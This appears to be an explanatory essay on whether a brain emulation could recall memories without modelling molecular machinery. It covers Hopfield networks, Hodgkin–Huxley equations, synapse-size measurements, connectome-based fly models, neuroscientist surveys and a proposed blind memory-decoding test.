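*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a simple network that recovers a whole memory from part of it. A version with eleven units is small enough to work through by hand. Each unit has the value +1 (active) or −1 (inactive) and receives input from the other ten. The network stores one pattern, and the cue is a copy of that pattern with the signs of units 2 and 5 flipped.

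| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | − |
| Cue | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | − | + | + | − |

The weight of each connection, which plays the part of a synapse's strength, depends on the stored pattern:

weight between two units = stored value of one × stored value of the other

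The weight between two units is +1 if they have the same value in the pattern and −1 if they differ. To recall the pattern, each unit multiplies the current value of every other unit by the weight between them and adds up the ten results. It becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if negative. All eleven units do this at the same time.

Unit 1 is correct. It gets +1 from each of eight correct units and −1 from each of the two wrong units, so its total is +6 and it stays at +1. Unit 2 is wrong, but nine of its inputs come from correct units and only one from a wrong unit, so its total is +8 and it switches to +1. Unit 5 gets a total of −8 and switches to −1. The other units all get totals of +6 or −6, with the correct sign, so a single update restores the whole pattern.

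The network can also recall the pattern after each unit loses any five of its ten inputs, even the five whose loss does the most harm. At most two of the remaining five inputs are wrong, so the right ones still outweigh them. If each unit lost six inputs, the remaining four could be two right and two wrong, which would cancel out.

The weights do not have to be exact either. With all ten inputs in place, recall still works if the weights vary in size, as long as the largest is less than four times the smallest. Their signs matter more, because a connection with the wrong sign turns correct information into an error.

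Recall does not use the rule that set the weights. The network would restore the pattern in the same way whether its 55 weights were calculated from a formula, learned through long experience, copied from another network or typed in from a list.

This proves that recall without the writing machinery is possible in principle, but the case is very easy because the network holds only one pattern, we know every weight, and the units are far simpler than neurons. Patterns stored in the same weights interfere with one another. In Hopfield's simulations of 100 units, which updated at random times instead of all at once, the network nearly always kept five stored patterns stable. With 15 patterns, only about half settled into a state with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up far from where they started.

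Weights also need to be more precise when a network stores more patterns. When Hopfield kept only the sign of each weight, the network could store about 36% fewer patterns at the same error rate. A brain may store many memories in overlapping sets of synapses, so an emulation could need much more accurate synaptic strengths than the eleven-unit example suggests.

### How ion channels become numbers

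A model can include what a neuron's ion channels do without representing each of these proteins. The standard example is the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley on the squid giant axon, an output fibre so thick that they could put an electrode inside it. They held the voltage across the membrane at chosen levels and measured the current that flowed. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, summed up the results in this equation:

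*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *g*<sub>K</sub>*n*⁴(*V* − *V*<sub>K</sub>) + *g*<sub>Na</sub>*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*<sub>Na</sub>) + *g*<sub>L</sub>(*V* − *V*<sub>L</sub>)

*I* is the current through a patch of membrane, *V* is the voltage relative to its resting value, and *C* is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The other three terms are the currents that potassium, sodium and all other ions carry. Each *g* is a conductance, a measure of how easily the ions can cross the membrane. For potassium and sodium, *g* is the maximum conductance. *V*<sub>K</sub>, *V*<sub>Na</sub> and *V*<sub>L</sub> are the voltages at which each current stops.

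The quantities *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the routes for potassium and sodium have opened. Each follows an equation of the same form, which for *n* is

d*n*/d*t* = α(1 − *n*) − β*n*

where α is the rate of opening and β the rate of closing. Both rates depend only on the voltage. At rest, the equations give *n* as about 0.32, so *n*⁴ is 0.01 and the membrane has 1% of its maximum potassium conductance. If the voltage inside the fibre suddenly rises by 100 millivolts and stays there, *n* heads towards 0.96, which corresponds to 86% of the maximum. It covers most of the distance in one or two milliseconds.

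These equations summarise the effects of the molecules without representing any channel individually. The number of potassium channels affects *g*<sub>K</sub>, and the way they change shape affects α and β. If learning gave a patch of membrane 10% more of the same channel, *g*<sub>K</sub> would go up by 10%. An emulation would need the new value, but not the identity of the protein that delivered the extra channels.

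Hodgkin and Huxley predicted how a nerve fibre fires without knowing what its membrane was made of. They fitted equations to their measurements at fixed voltages, then used those equations without further adjustment to predict the shape of a spike, its speed along the fibre and the pause before the fibre could fire again. The predictions were fairly accurate. They warned that this did not prove their ideas about the mechanism, since quite different equations would probably have worked as well. This is encouraging for recall, because it means a model can get the signals right even if its molecular explanation is wrong.

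The equations cover only the short-term behaviour of one kind of fibre. In a living neuron, sodium leaks in and potassium leaks out, and the fibre would slowly run down if protein pumps did not reverse this. Hodgkin and Huxley treated *V*<sub>K</sub> and *V*<sub>Na</sub> as constants, so their calculated fibre never runs down even though it has no pumps. This is a reasonable shortcut for a second of recall. Over a longer period, or in a neuron that fires heavily, the pumps might not keep up and the constants would have to change.

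### Levels of emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out eleven levels of detail at which a model could represent a brain. The simplest treats the brain as a set of computational modules, and the most detailed includes quantum interactions between molecules. The middle levels matter most here, and each includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Name | What it adds |
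|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, and currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules involved in metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |

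A model that used the Hodgkin–Huxley equations would be at level 5. The molecular switches that might maintain a memory, such as phosphorylated CaMKII or PKMζ bound to KIBRA, appear only at levels 7 and 8. A model at level 4 or 5 would include them only through their effect on a synapse.

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need a model at level 4, 5 or 6, so most participants expected it to work without tracking proteins. Two thought something simpler might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. These are only the opinions of a small group in 2007, but the group was considering emulations that could learn as well as remember, so recall alone might need less detail.

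Whether any of these levels is enough depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. When two processes differ greatly in size, speed or energy, the larger or slower one may not depend on the details of the smaller or faster one. For example, a computer's logic does not depend on the exact path of each electron through its circuits. But in a turbulent fluid, small swirls keep affecting large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones accurately without including the small ones. If the brain had no scale separation at all, a faithful emulation at any practical level would be impossible.

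Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the separation may occur at the synapse, where a model could replace the detailed chemistry with a simple description of its effect on signals and strengths. In the two-state model described earlier, a synapse at *x* = 0.6 takes weeks to reach 2, and *x* rises by only about 0.0000002 in one second. Holding *x* constant during a brief recall would therefore introduce a negligible error.

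One objection is that small disturbances in a brain sometimes have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. They also note that networks of only three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences between two copies of a network grow until the copies no longer match.

But a real brain is noisy too, and would not produce exactly the same spikes if given the same cue twice. An emulation only has to respond in a way the original might have. Some networks, such as the eleven-unit one, also correct errors instead of magnifying them. Nobody has shown that every memory circuit in the brain does this.

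The best evidence from a whole brain comes from the fruit fly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley that used the wiring diagram of the fly's 140,000 neurons. Each model neuron's firing depended on its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. When the researchers fed in signals for sugar, activity spread through the network much as it does in real flies. The model also reproduced activity involved in grooming.

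This is impressive for a model without individual proteins. However, feeding and grooming are largely innate, the researchers had silenced most of the model brain, and the model did not learn. The result supports the idea that connections and a few parameters can produce behaviour, but does not test whether they can reproduce what a particular fly has learned.

### What might the parameters leave out?

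Some memories are probably not stored in the brain's lasting structure. A person may hold a telephone number in mind through continuing brain activity, which a scan of preserved tissue would not capture. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect an emulation to have amnesia for the time just before the scan. This loss would hardly affect long-term memories, since patients keep those when deep cooling stops the brain's electrical activity.

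A more serious worry is that recall may depend on something nobody has thought to include. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would very likely need neurotransmitters, neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond) and ion channels that were still undiscovered. In 2008, researchers knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and by one estimate about 50 transmitters remained to be found.

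These gaps may matter less than they seem to. If an undiscovered channel works the same way in every neuron of a certain type, recordings from those neurons will include its effects, and so will a model fitted to the recordings. Hodgkin and Huxley modelled channels this way without having identified them.

In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung similarly suggests that neurons of the same type have their channels distributed in the same way and so behave alike. Researchers could then build one model for each type and use it for everyone. Only the connectome, with each neuron labelled by type, would be unique to a person.

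If learning changes the same property by different amounts in neurons of the same type, a standard model would give them all the average value and lose any information stored in the differences. The trained Purkinje cells may be an example, and so may the sea slug's sensory neurons, which training makes more excitable. Seung's proposal is therefore too simple for at least some kinds of learning.

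A model could include the missing property as another parameter, but only if someone has found it. Researchers could look for missing properties by training each animal to form one of two memories, emulating its brain and checking whether the emulation recalled the right one. If the emulations recalled the wrong memory even though every measured value was accurate, the model would be missing a property or its equations would be wrong.

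Finding the values of an emulation's parameters is also a major obstacle, whichever parameters it includes. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the Oxford workshop, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the workshop's report concentrated on scanning the brain's structure. He thought it had not explicitly addressed system identification, the problem of working out how an unknown system turns inputs into outputs (*Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, 2014). Schons likewise argues that the main difficulty in emulating even small brains is getting the data to set the parameters, and that computing power is a lesser problem.

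Structure alone may not be enough for recall. According to Seung, the original wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* did not show which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory. The equivalent in the eleven-unit network would be knowing every connection but not whether its weight was +1 or −1, which would not be enough to recall the pattern.

### Signals that bypass the synapse

Neurons can also affect one another without a synapse between them, because a neurotransmitter may leak out of one synapse and drift to a more distant neuron. A wiring diagram does not show this. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which the dopamine from a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away, with a half-life of 100 milliseconds. If brain tissue has one synapse per cubic micrometre, a sphere of that radius contains more than 30,000 synapses. The signal is also fast enough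 to affect a memory during recall.

Seung considers this the main threat to emulation based on the connectome. He writes that if such signals turn out to be critical, researchers might have to abandon the connectome and simulate every atom in the brain, which would take an absurd amount of computing power.

But there are many levels of detail between a wiring diagram and a collection of atoms. A level 6 model, for example, could divide the space between cells into small volumes and calculate how much dopamine each contains. It would need data on where neurons release dopamine, how quickly the tissue removes it and how strongly each neuron responds. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it somewhat likely that an emulation would need something like this and rated the difficulty as medium. A good scan would already show the shape of the spaces through which the dopamine spreads.

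Neurons can also affect each other electrically without synapses, because current from one neuron's spikes may slightly change how easily its neighbours fire. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating these effects across the human brain would take about 1.4 trillion small compartments and 10 terabytes of memory, which they considered manageable compared with simulating the neurons themselves.

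Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are harder to deal with because researchers know less about what they compute. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University, who objected that earlier speakers had ignored glia and that no good computational models of them exist. Glia affect nearby neurons, but their calcium signals last seconds or longer. If a memory comes back in half a second, their state might stay nearly constant during recall, so a model could include it in the starting values. Recalling a long story is different because the glia would have time to respond to the neurons' activity.

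None of these additions would require modelling the machinery that wrote the memory. For example, a model can calculate how dopamine spreads during recall without representing how dopamine once helped strengthen a synapse.

### Values that change during recall

The claim that synaptic strengths barely change during recall is false if taken literally. Many synapses briefly weaken or strengthen when used repeatedly, and this can happen within tens of milliseconds. The two synapses from the first section both produce an average response of 1 millivolt, but one has five release sites with a release chance of 0.4, and the other has ten with a chance of 0.2. Suppose three spikes arrive too quickly for a site to refill after releasing its packet.

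| Spike | Average response, five sites | Average response, ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 mV | 1.00 mV |
| Second | 0.60 mV | 0.80 mV |
| Third | 0.36 mV | 0.64 mV |

A model that gave both synapses a fixed strength of 1 millivolt would be wrong from the second spike on. A model can avoid this error by keeping the number of sites and the release chance fixed and tracking how many sites are ready. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, models of such effects usually need one to three extra variables per synapse. The premise should therefore be that the parameters governing these rapid changes stay nearly constant, even though the response changes.

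Recall also causes slower changes, which are harder to dismiss. *Retrieval-extinction of drug memory requires AMPA receptor trafficking* reports that repeated doses of morphine strengthened AMPA receptor signalling in the prelimbic cortex of mice. This signalling had fallen ten minutes after the mice recalled the drug experience. It was still low at two and four hours, and was high again at six.

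An emulation with fixed parameters would not reproduce this drop. Given the same cue an hour later, it might respond more strongly than the mouse would. But the experiment did not measure the first few seconds, and a drop over ten minutes is compatible with almost no change during a brief recall.

Some memory tests last for minutes, which gives the receptors more time to change. This may be why drugs that block protein synthesis sometimes impair recall. The review *AMPA Receptors* finds general agreement that recall needs a stable level of the receptor component GluA1 at the synapse. Researchers do not yet know whether the neuron keeps the level stable by making new GluA1, moving existing receptors or modifying them.

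An emulation could hold the number of AMPA receptors at a synapse constant, unless the neuron replaces one kind with another that lets in more calcium. That change could make the synapse behave differently even if the number of receptors stayed the same, so the model would also need a parameter for the kind of receptor.

The case for treating the parameters as nearly constant rests more on how slow most known molecular changes are than on direct measurements. In 2018, Pereyra and colleagues described knowledge of the molecular mechanisms of recall as "surprisingly scarce and fragmentary". A direct test would measure the strengths of an engram's synapses during the first seconds of natural recall.

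### Simulating a brain and duplicating one

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a simulation of a brain lacks the brain's causal powers, which a machine would need to understand anything. On this view, a computer that simulated recall could produce the right responses without remembering anything, just as a computer can simulate a fire without burning.

Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, makes the distinction more precise. A system simulates a target if its states match the mathematical structure of a model of the target. To duplicate the target, it must also have the same relevant physical properties and change through the same relevant causal processes. (Brinz's "simulation" is a broad term, and it includes what this field calls emulation.)

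Brinz illustrates this with a simple model of a forest fire, in which a burning tree ignites the trees next to it. A computer running the model only simulates the fire. If students follow the model's rules by lighting candles on a chessboard, the candles really burn, but the students spread the fire. If they set out matches close enough for each one to light the next, they have duplicated the parts of the forest fire that the model describes.

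These standards rule out an ordinary computer when applied to a detailed model of the mammalian brain. Brinz concludes that a duplicate would need, among other things, spiking voltages, the movement of ions, and synapses that respond to dopamine. An ordinary computer would not even duplicate the brain's computations. When activity in a neuron doubles, the computer stores a different string of ones and zeros, but no voltage inside it doubles. Chips that represent a synapse's strength as an electrical resistance come closer.

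However, emulated recall requires only the right response to a cue, not a duplicate in this sense. Someone who worked through the eleven-unit network with a pencil would duplicate nothing about a neuron but would still get the correct pattern. Recall is more like a calculation than a fire, because a different material can produce the same answer. If the emulation controlled a robot, its memory of where a mouse had found food could guide the robot to that place.

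Brinz raises a subtler problem about whether a computer can reproduce the brain's internal causal dynamics, as an emulation is supposed to. In a computer's memory, the components that represent two connected neurons need be in no closer physical contact than those that represent two unconnected ones. But the program still makes one neuron's activity depend on the other's, and recall needs this kind of dependence, however the components are physically arranged. If someone changed the stored strength of the connection, the emulation would respond differently to the cue, just as the brain would if the synapse changed.

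Searle's objection is stronger if "remembering" means having the experience of remembering. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that replacing a person's neurons one at a time with computer chips would leave the person's experience unchanged. Mazviita Chirimuuta, another philosopher, replies that a perfect substitute for a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate. The evidence about proteins and memory doesn't settle which of them is right, but an emulation could give the remembered response either way.

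Chirimuuta's point could also apply to recall itself if chips make poor substitutes for neurons because they ignore some of the ways neurons communicate. A chip in a living brain would have to detect and release real chemicals. In an emulation, the neighbouring neurons are also modelled, so a number for the amount of dopamine can do the same job as dopamine, as long as the number is right.

Hardware may matter for practical reasons. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) leaves open how closely a machine must resemble living tissue to match the brain's robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency. An emulation on ordinary computers might use far more power than a brain and run far more slowly, but neither problem would make its memories wrong.

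Under Brinz's definitions, a system simulates a brain only relative to some model of the brain. A computer emulation could therefore match its model perfectly and still fail to recall a memory, if the model left out something that learning had changed. Building the same model out of artificial neurons would not bring the memory back.

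## How much of a synapse's molecular state would have to be measured?

A model can leave proteins out of its calculations and still depend on measurements of them. In the fruit fly, for example, the neurotransmitter glutamate can excite or inhibit a neuron, depending on the receptor it binds to. To emulate such a synapse, researchers would have to find out which receptor is there. They would then enter its effect as a plus or minus sign, and the model would not need to represent the receptor itself.

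Measuring every protein at every synapse even once would be an enormous job, but it may not be necessary. Researchers could look up any property that is the same in all neurons of a type, and calculate any property that closely follows a synapse's shape. They would have to measure a molecule in the individual brain only if learning changes it by different amounts in similar neurons and they couldn't infer its effect from something easier to observe.

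### What a synapse's size reveals

Electron microscopes show neurons in enough detail to find every synapse and measure its size. *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (Holler, Köstinger and colleagues, 2021) found that a synapse's strength is proportional to its size in the mouse cortex. According to the University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength*, the researchers put electrodes into two neighbouring neurons in a slice of brain, made one fire and measured the response in the other. They also filled both cells with dye and marked every place where their branches touched, then used an electron microscope to see which of these contacts were synapses and how large they were.

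Researchers could therefore estimate synaptic strength from a scan without molecular labels, at least for this kind of connection between excitatory cells. The scan might not show how a synapse responds to several spikes in quick succession, which also depends on the number of release sites. Holler and colleagues estimated an average of at least 2.7 sites per synapse.

It is also unclear whether the rule holds at all synapses. *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* suggests that size and strength may not match at a giant synapse in the auditory system. The uncertainty about multi-synaptic boutons, the terminals that stood out in the studies of engram cells and hibernation, is more worrying for memory. According to *Multi-synaptic boutons are a feature of CA1 hippocampal connections*, nobody knows how well the usual link between structure and function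 holds for them.

Counting the synapses between two neurons is a poorer guide to the strength of their connection than measuring those synapses. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reports recordings from pairs of cells in the rat cortex. Responses varied 20-fold but correlated only weakly with the number of synapses between the cells. In simulations, differences in the probability of neurotransmitter release explained most of the variation.

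### How precisely would a scan have to measure size?

If synapses reached their sizes largely by chance, measuring those sizes precisely would be pointless. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, checked this using the occasional cases in which one axon contacts two spines on the same dendrite. The two synapses have received the same incoming spikes and belong to the same receiving neuron, so learning should have given them the same strength.

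A block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres contained ten pairs of spines in which one axon contacted both spines on the same dendrite. Seven more pairs came from two other animals. The two spine heads in a pair were nearly the same size. When one axon contacted spines on different dendrites, the spine heads were no more alike in size than those paired at random.

Spine heads as a whole varied 60-fold in volume. Given how closely the pairs matched, Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 distinguishable sizes would fit into this range, each about 18% larger than the one below. The amount of information needed to specify one of 26 sizes is

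log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, later analysed the same block of tissue with a method that makes fewer assumptions. They sorted 288 spines into bins whose width depended on the typical mismatch within a pair, which gave 24 sizes. Each synapse could store 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but some are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1. The estimate of 24 has a standard error of 5.4 because it rests on only ten pairs. The study is also not an independent replication, since it used the same tissue. Storage capacity may also change with experience. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that it rose in the rat dentate gyrus after LTP.

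These figures describe how finely a synapse can be set, not how much it contributes to any particular memory. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that an ideal observer could read a synapse's strength and location directly, whereas a brain has to retrieve the information through the firing of neurons. Location can carry as much information as strength. If a new synapse could have formed on any of 26 neurons, the one it formed on also provides up to 4.7 bits, and an ordinary wiring diagram already records that.

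On the scale Samavat and colleagues used, the typical mismatch between paired spines was 0.12, while the average error in measuring a spine was only about 0.01. An electron microscope can therefore measure spine size more precisely than the brain appears to set it, which is encouraging for scanning.

Recall may not need that much precision anyway. Because neurotransmitter release is partly random, a few spikes say little about a synapse's exact strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it takes to average out this randomness:

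number of spikes = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × 0.083²)

Here *p* is the chance of release, and 0.083 measures the mismatch between paired spines. If *p* is 0.2, it takes about 580 spikes, or nearly ten minutes at one spike per second. During a few seconds of recall, a 10% error in one synapse would have little detectable effect on the receiving neuron, and random errors across many synapses would partly cancel. An error that made every synapse of one type 10% too strong would not cancel, so a systematic mistake in converting size to strength could do more harm than imprecise measurements.

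### What electron microscopy misses

An electron microscope shows little about which molecules are present. Zanichelli and colleagues say it mostly misses neurotransmitters, receptor types, ion channels and the proteins that distinguish classes of neuron. In *Connectomes*, a review of wiring diagrams and their uses, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) add electrical connections called gap junctions and the influence of neuromodulators.

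| Missing from most wiring diagrams | Why recall might depend on it | Possible substitute for measuring it in every neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotransmitter | Helps determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Prediction from the synapse's appearance, with some errors |
| Receptor types | Can reverse a synapse's sign or change its response | Typical receptors for the two types of neuron |
| Ion channels | Affect how easily a neuron fires | Recordings from other neurons of the same type |
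| Neuromodulators | Can make the same circuit behave differently | Typical levels for an animal in a similar state |
| Gap junctions | Let current pass directly between neurons | Typical coupling between the two types of neuron |

The substitutes in the last column fail if learning has changed the property in only some neurons. Electrical excitability is the clearest risk, because a neuron that training has made more excitable could look unchanged under an electron microscope.

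Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists a version of this question. The median estimate of the chance of emulating an animal's memory behaviour from its preserved brain was 40%, rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's brain cells beforehand. Many respondents evidently thought that structure alone leaves out some information specific to the individual animal.

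### Adding labels with expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy can show both wiring and molecules. Researchers embed brain tissue in a gel that swells, which moves the tissue's molecules apart while roughly keeping their arrangement. If the gel expands sixteenfold in every direction, two proteins that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. Fluorescent labels that stick to chosen proteins, such as receptors or channels, can then show where they are.

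Zanichelli and colleagues think the method may also be cheaper than electron microscopy for mammalian brains. One reason is barcoding, which gives each neuron its own combination of marker molecules. Software can then recognise two separated pieces of a fibre as parts of the same cell, so people have fewer tracing errors to correct.

A label finds only what it was designed to find, and it may show that a protein is present without showing its state. To read a switch like Lisman's, for instance, researchers would need a label that distinguishes CaMKII carrying a phosphate from CaMKII without one. Since scanning destroys the tissue, they would have to choose their labels before knowing whether an emulation worked.

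A preserved brain could contain molecular details that a particular scan does not record. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, the method in the neuroscientists' survey, fixes a brain with chemicals before cooling it for storage. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expect it to keep proteins, RNA and DNA in place, although it stops electrical activity and lets the differences in ion concentration across cell membranes fade.

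Nobody yet knows which details to look for, so it is hard to decide what data to collect first. The report by Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately omits a detailed discussion of large-scale protein and RNA measurements, so it can't settle how much of a synapse's molecular state matters. Datasets that combine structural, molecular and functional measurements from the same individual animal are extremely rare. The report recommends collecting them in worms, fish and flies, then using models to find out which details are essential.

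### How well do models built from wiring work?

The Berkeley fly model contains very little molecular information. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues combined the fly's wiring with predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter. They took nearly all the other values from earlier research and adjusted only one, the effect of a single synapse. With the real wiring, signals from sugar-sensing neurons activated a feeding motor neuron in every simulation. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations.

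They also used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its mouthparts when stimulated. The model identified 11 types, and 10 of them worked in real flies. It missed another four. Shiu and colleagues report an accuracy above 90%, but most types had no effect, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 87% of them. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are more impressive.

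The model wrongly predicted that neurons called Usnea do not matter for feeding in flies. Shiu and colleagues suspected that these cells signal with neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that the model left out. When they reduced an enzyme needed to make neuropeptides in those cells alone, it had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cells. With a label for neuropeptides, the researchers might have known that their model of Usnea was incomplete.

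Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, treated more of the missing properties as unknown. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. From measurements of gene activity, they determined which neurotransmitters and receptors the cell types used, and so whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. That left 734 unknown values, mainly the strength of a single synapse between each pair of cell types. They found these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without recordings of neurons.

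They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether brightening or darkening excited each of the 32 cell types for which the answer was known. They also identified the fly's main motion-detecting neurons. Networks with the same wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted the responses to light and dark well, but predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly.

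This method of filling gaps can't easily recover a personal memory. Every healthy fly detects motion, so researchers know what the fly's network should do. But to train an emulation to take the right route through a maze that a particular mouse had learned, they would already have to know what the mouse had learned, and the training would put the memory into the emulation instead of reading it from the brain.

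Wiring can leave much of a neuron's behavior undetermined. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that each contribute 1 unit when active. If its threshold is 0.5, it fires when either input is active. If its threshold is 1.5, it fires only when both are. The wiring is the same in both cases, but one recording of the neuron with a single active input would show which threshold it has.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this problem in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. In a talk on the work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar, 2024), Beiran described training one artificial network to imitate another with the same connections but different properties in its neurons and synapses. The connections alone often did not determine what the network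 would do. According to the talk's summary, recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity. Nobody can make such recordings in a brain that is already preserved, so molecular measurements would have to remove the ambiguity instead.

By 2026, researchers were using models built from wiring to make new predictions that experiments confirmed. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a simulation of the fly's nerve cord (the counterpart of the spinal cord) that suggested DNb08, a neuron nobody had tested, drives rhythmic leg movements. When researchers activated DNb08 with light, the legs moved rhythmically, in a different way from walking. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, predicted from connections alone, without a simulation, that certain cells help flies see shapes, and later recordings supported this.

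Work on mammals is at an earlier stage. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that the mouse models included one with 230,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex, out of 70 million in the whole brain. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes artificial networks that start from wiring measured in the mouse visual cortex and learn decision-making tasks better than networks without that wiring. This shows that the wiring is a useful starting point for learning, but the study doesn't test whether the network contains anything the mouse had learned.

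None of these models has recovered a learned memory. In both 2024 fly models, a connection's strength depends on its number of synapses and a shared scale. If learning had made one connection stronger without adding synapses, neither model would include the change. A test of memory would have to add synapse sizes, molecular labels or both to the models.

### What neuroscientists think a scan would need

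Neuroscientists disagree even about what is possible in principle. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked them whether someone with sufficiently advanced techniques could read a specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included its biomolecules. Of those who answered, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

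Most respondents also thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some cases. This is compatible with the view, held by 70.5%, that long-term memory lies mainly in connections and their strengths, because researchers could need the molecular measurements to work out those strengths. The survey did not ask respondents to separate measuring a molecule from simulating it, so we don't know how many reasoned this way.

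Respondents were also split on decoding memories from a well-preserved brain, and the median of 41% fell between two peaks in the distribution of answers. The median was 30% among engram specialists and 50% among the other group, who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 33 of the 312 respondents were engram specialists.

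Response rates were low, at 12.1% for the engram specialists and 7.3% for the others. People with strong views on brain preservation may have been more likely to reply, though this is less of a concern because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. The researchers are not neutral. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which focuses on preserving people in the hope of reviving them later. McKenzie, of Apex Neuroscience, studies brain preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston, of Monash University, has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. Their interests don't make the answers wrong, but a repeat of the survey by a different group would be useful.

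McKenzie and Kendziorra also took part in a smaller survey of 22 people who work in biostasis, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025). Of the respondents, 81% placed memory mainly in connections and their strengths. The same percentage said that traceable wiring in enough parts of a brain would convince them that most long-term memories had survived. Maps of biomolecules would convince 43%. Some respondents doubted all such indirect measures without experiments that decode memories, and one wanted proof in a mammal that preserving connections correlates with preserving memories.

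### A blind test

To provide that proof, researchers could train animals, preserve their brains and ask another team to work out what each animal had learned. Suppose 20 mice visit two chambers, A and B. Half receive shocks in A and half in B, with the same number of shocks and the same time in each chamber. The researchers check that every mouse remembers, then preserve the brains and label them with random codes. The second team must then use each brain to determine which chamber the mouse feared.

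The test has to compare two memories of the same kind, because if half the mice had received no shocks, the team might succeed by finding signs of stress. With two equally likely answers, random guessing would get at least 15 of the 20 right only about 2% of the time. The team could prepare by studying other brains with known training, as long as it settled on its method before seeing the 20 test brains.

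Such a test could also show how much molecular detail matters. One team would receive only the wiring, a second would also receive the sizes of the synapses, a third would add the locations of receptors and channels, and a fourth would add a wider set of proteins and RNA. Using separate teams would stop earlier guesses from influencing later ones. If synapse sizes were enough, there would be little reason to measure receptors for this kind of memory. If only the team with the RNA data succeeded, the rival theories that memory is stored inside the cell would look much stronger.

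Failure with every set of data would be harder to interpret. The memory might depend on something nobody had measured, or the team might not have understood the code. An emulation would avoid the second problem, because the researchers could present it with chambers A and B and see which one triggered fear. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that if an emulation recalled something, researchers could alter parts of the emulation to learn which features the memory depended on.

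Some existing work comes close to parts of this test. The study that mapped engram cells in the mouse hippocampus compared shocked with unshocked mice, but it relied on labels added in advance. The task for the Aspirational Neuroscience prize is almost identical to the second team's.

Fruit flies might be the best animals to start with, since researchers have already mapped whole fly brains and know which region is central to learning about smells. Researchers could train some flies to avoid one odour and others to avoid another. Correctly identifying which odour a fly was trained to avoid would supply only one bit of information, far less than a maze route or a password. But the answer would have to come from what that fly had learned, and no model of innate feeding or vision can show what a fly has learned.

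## What would an emulation need in order to go on learning?

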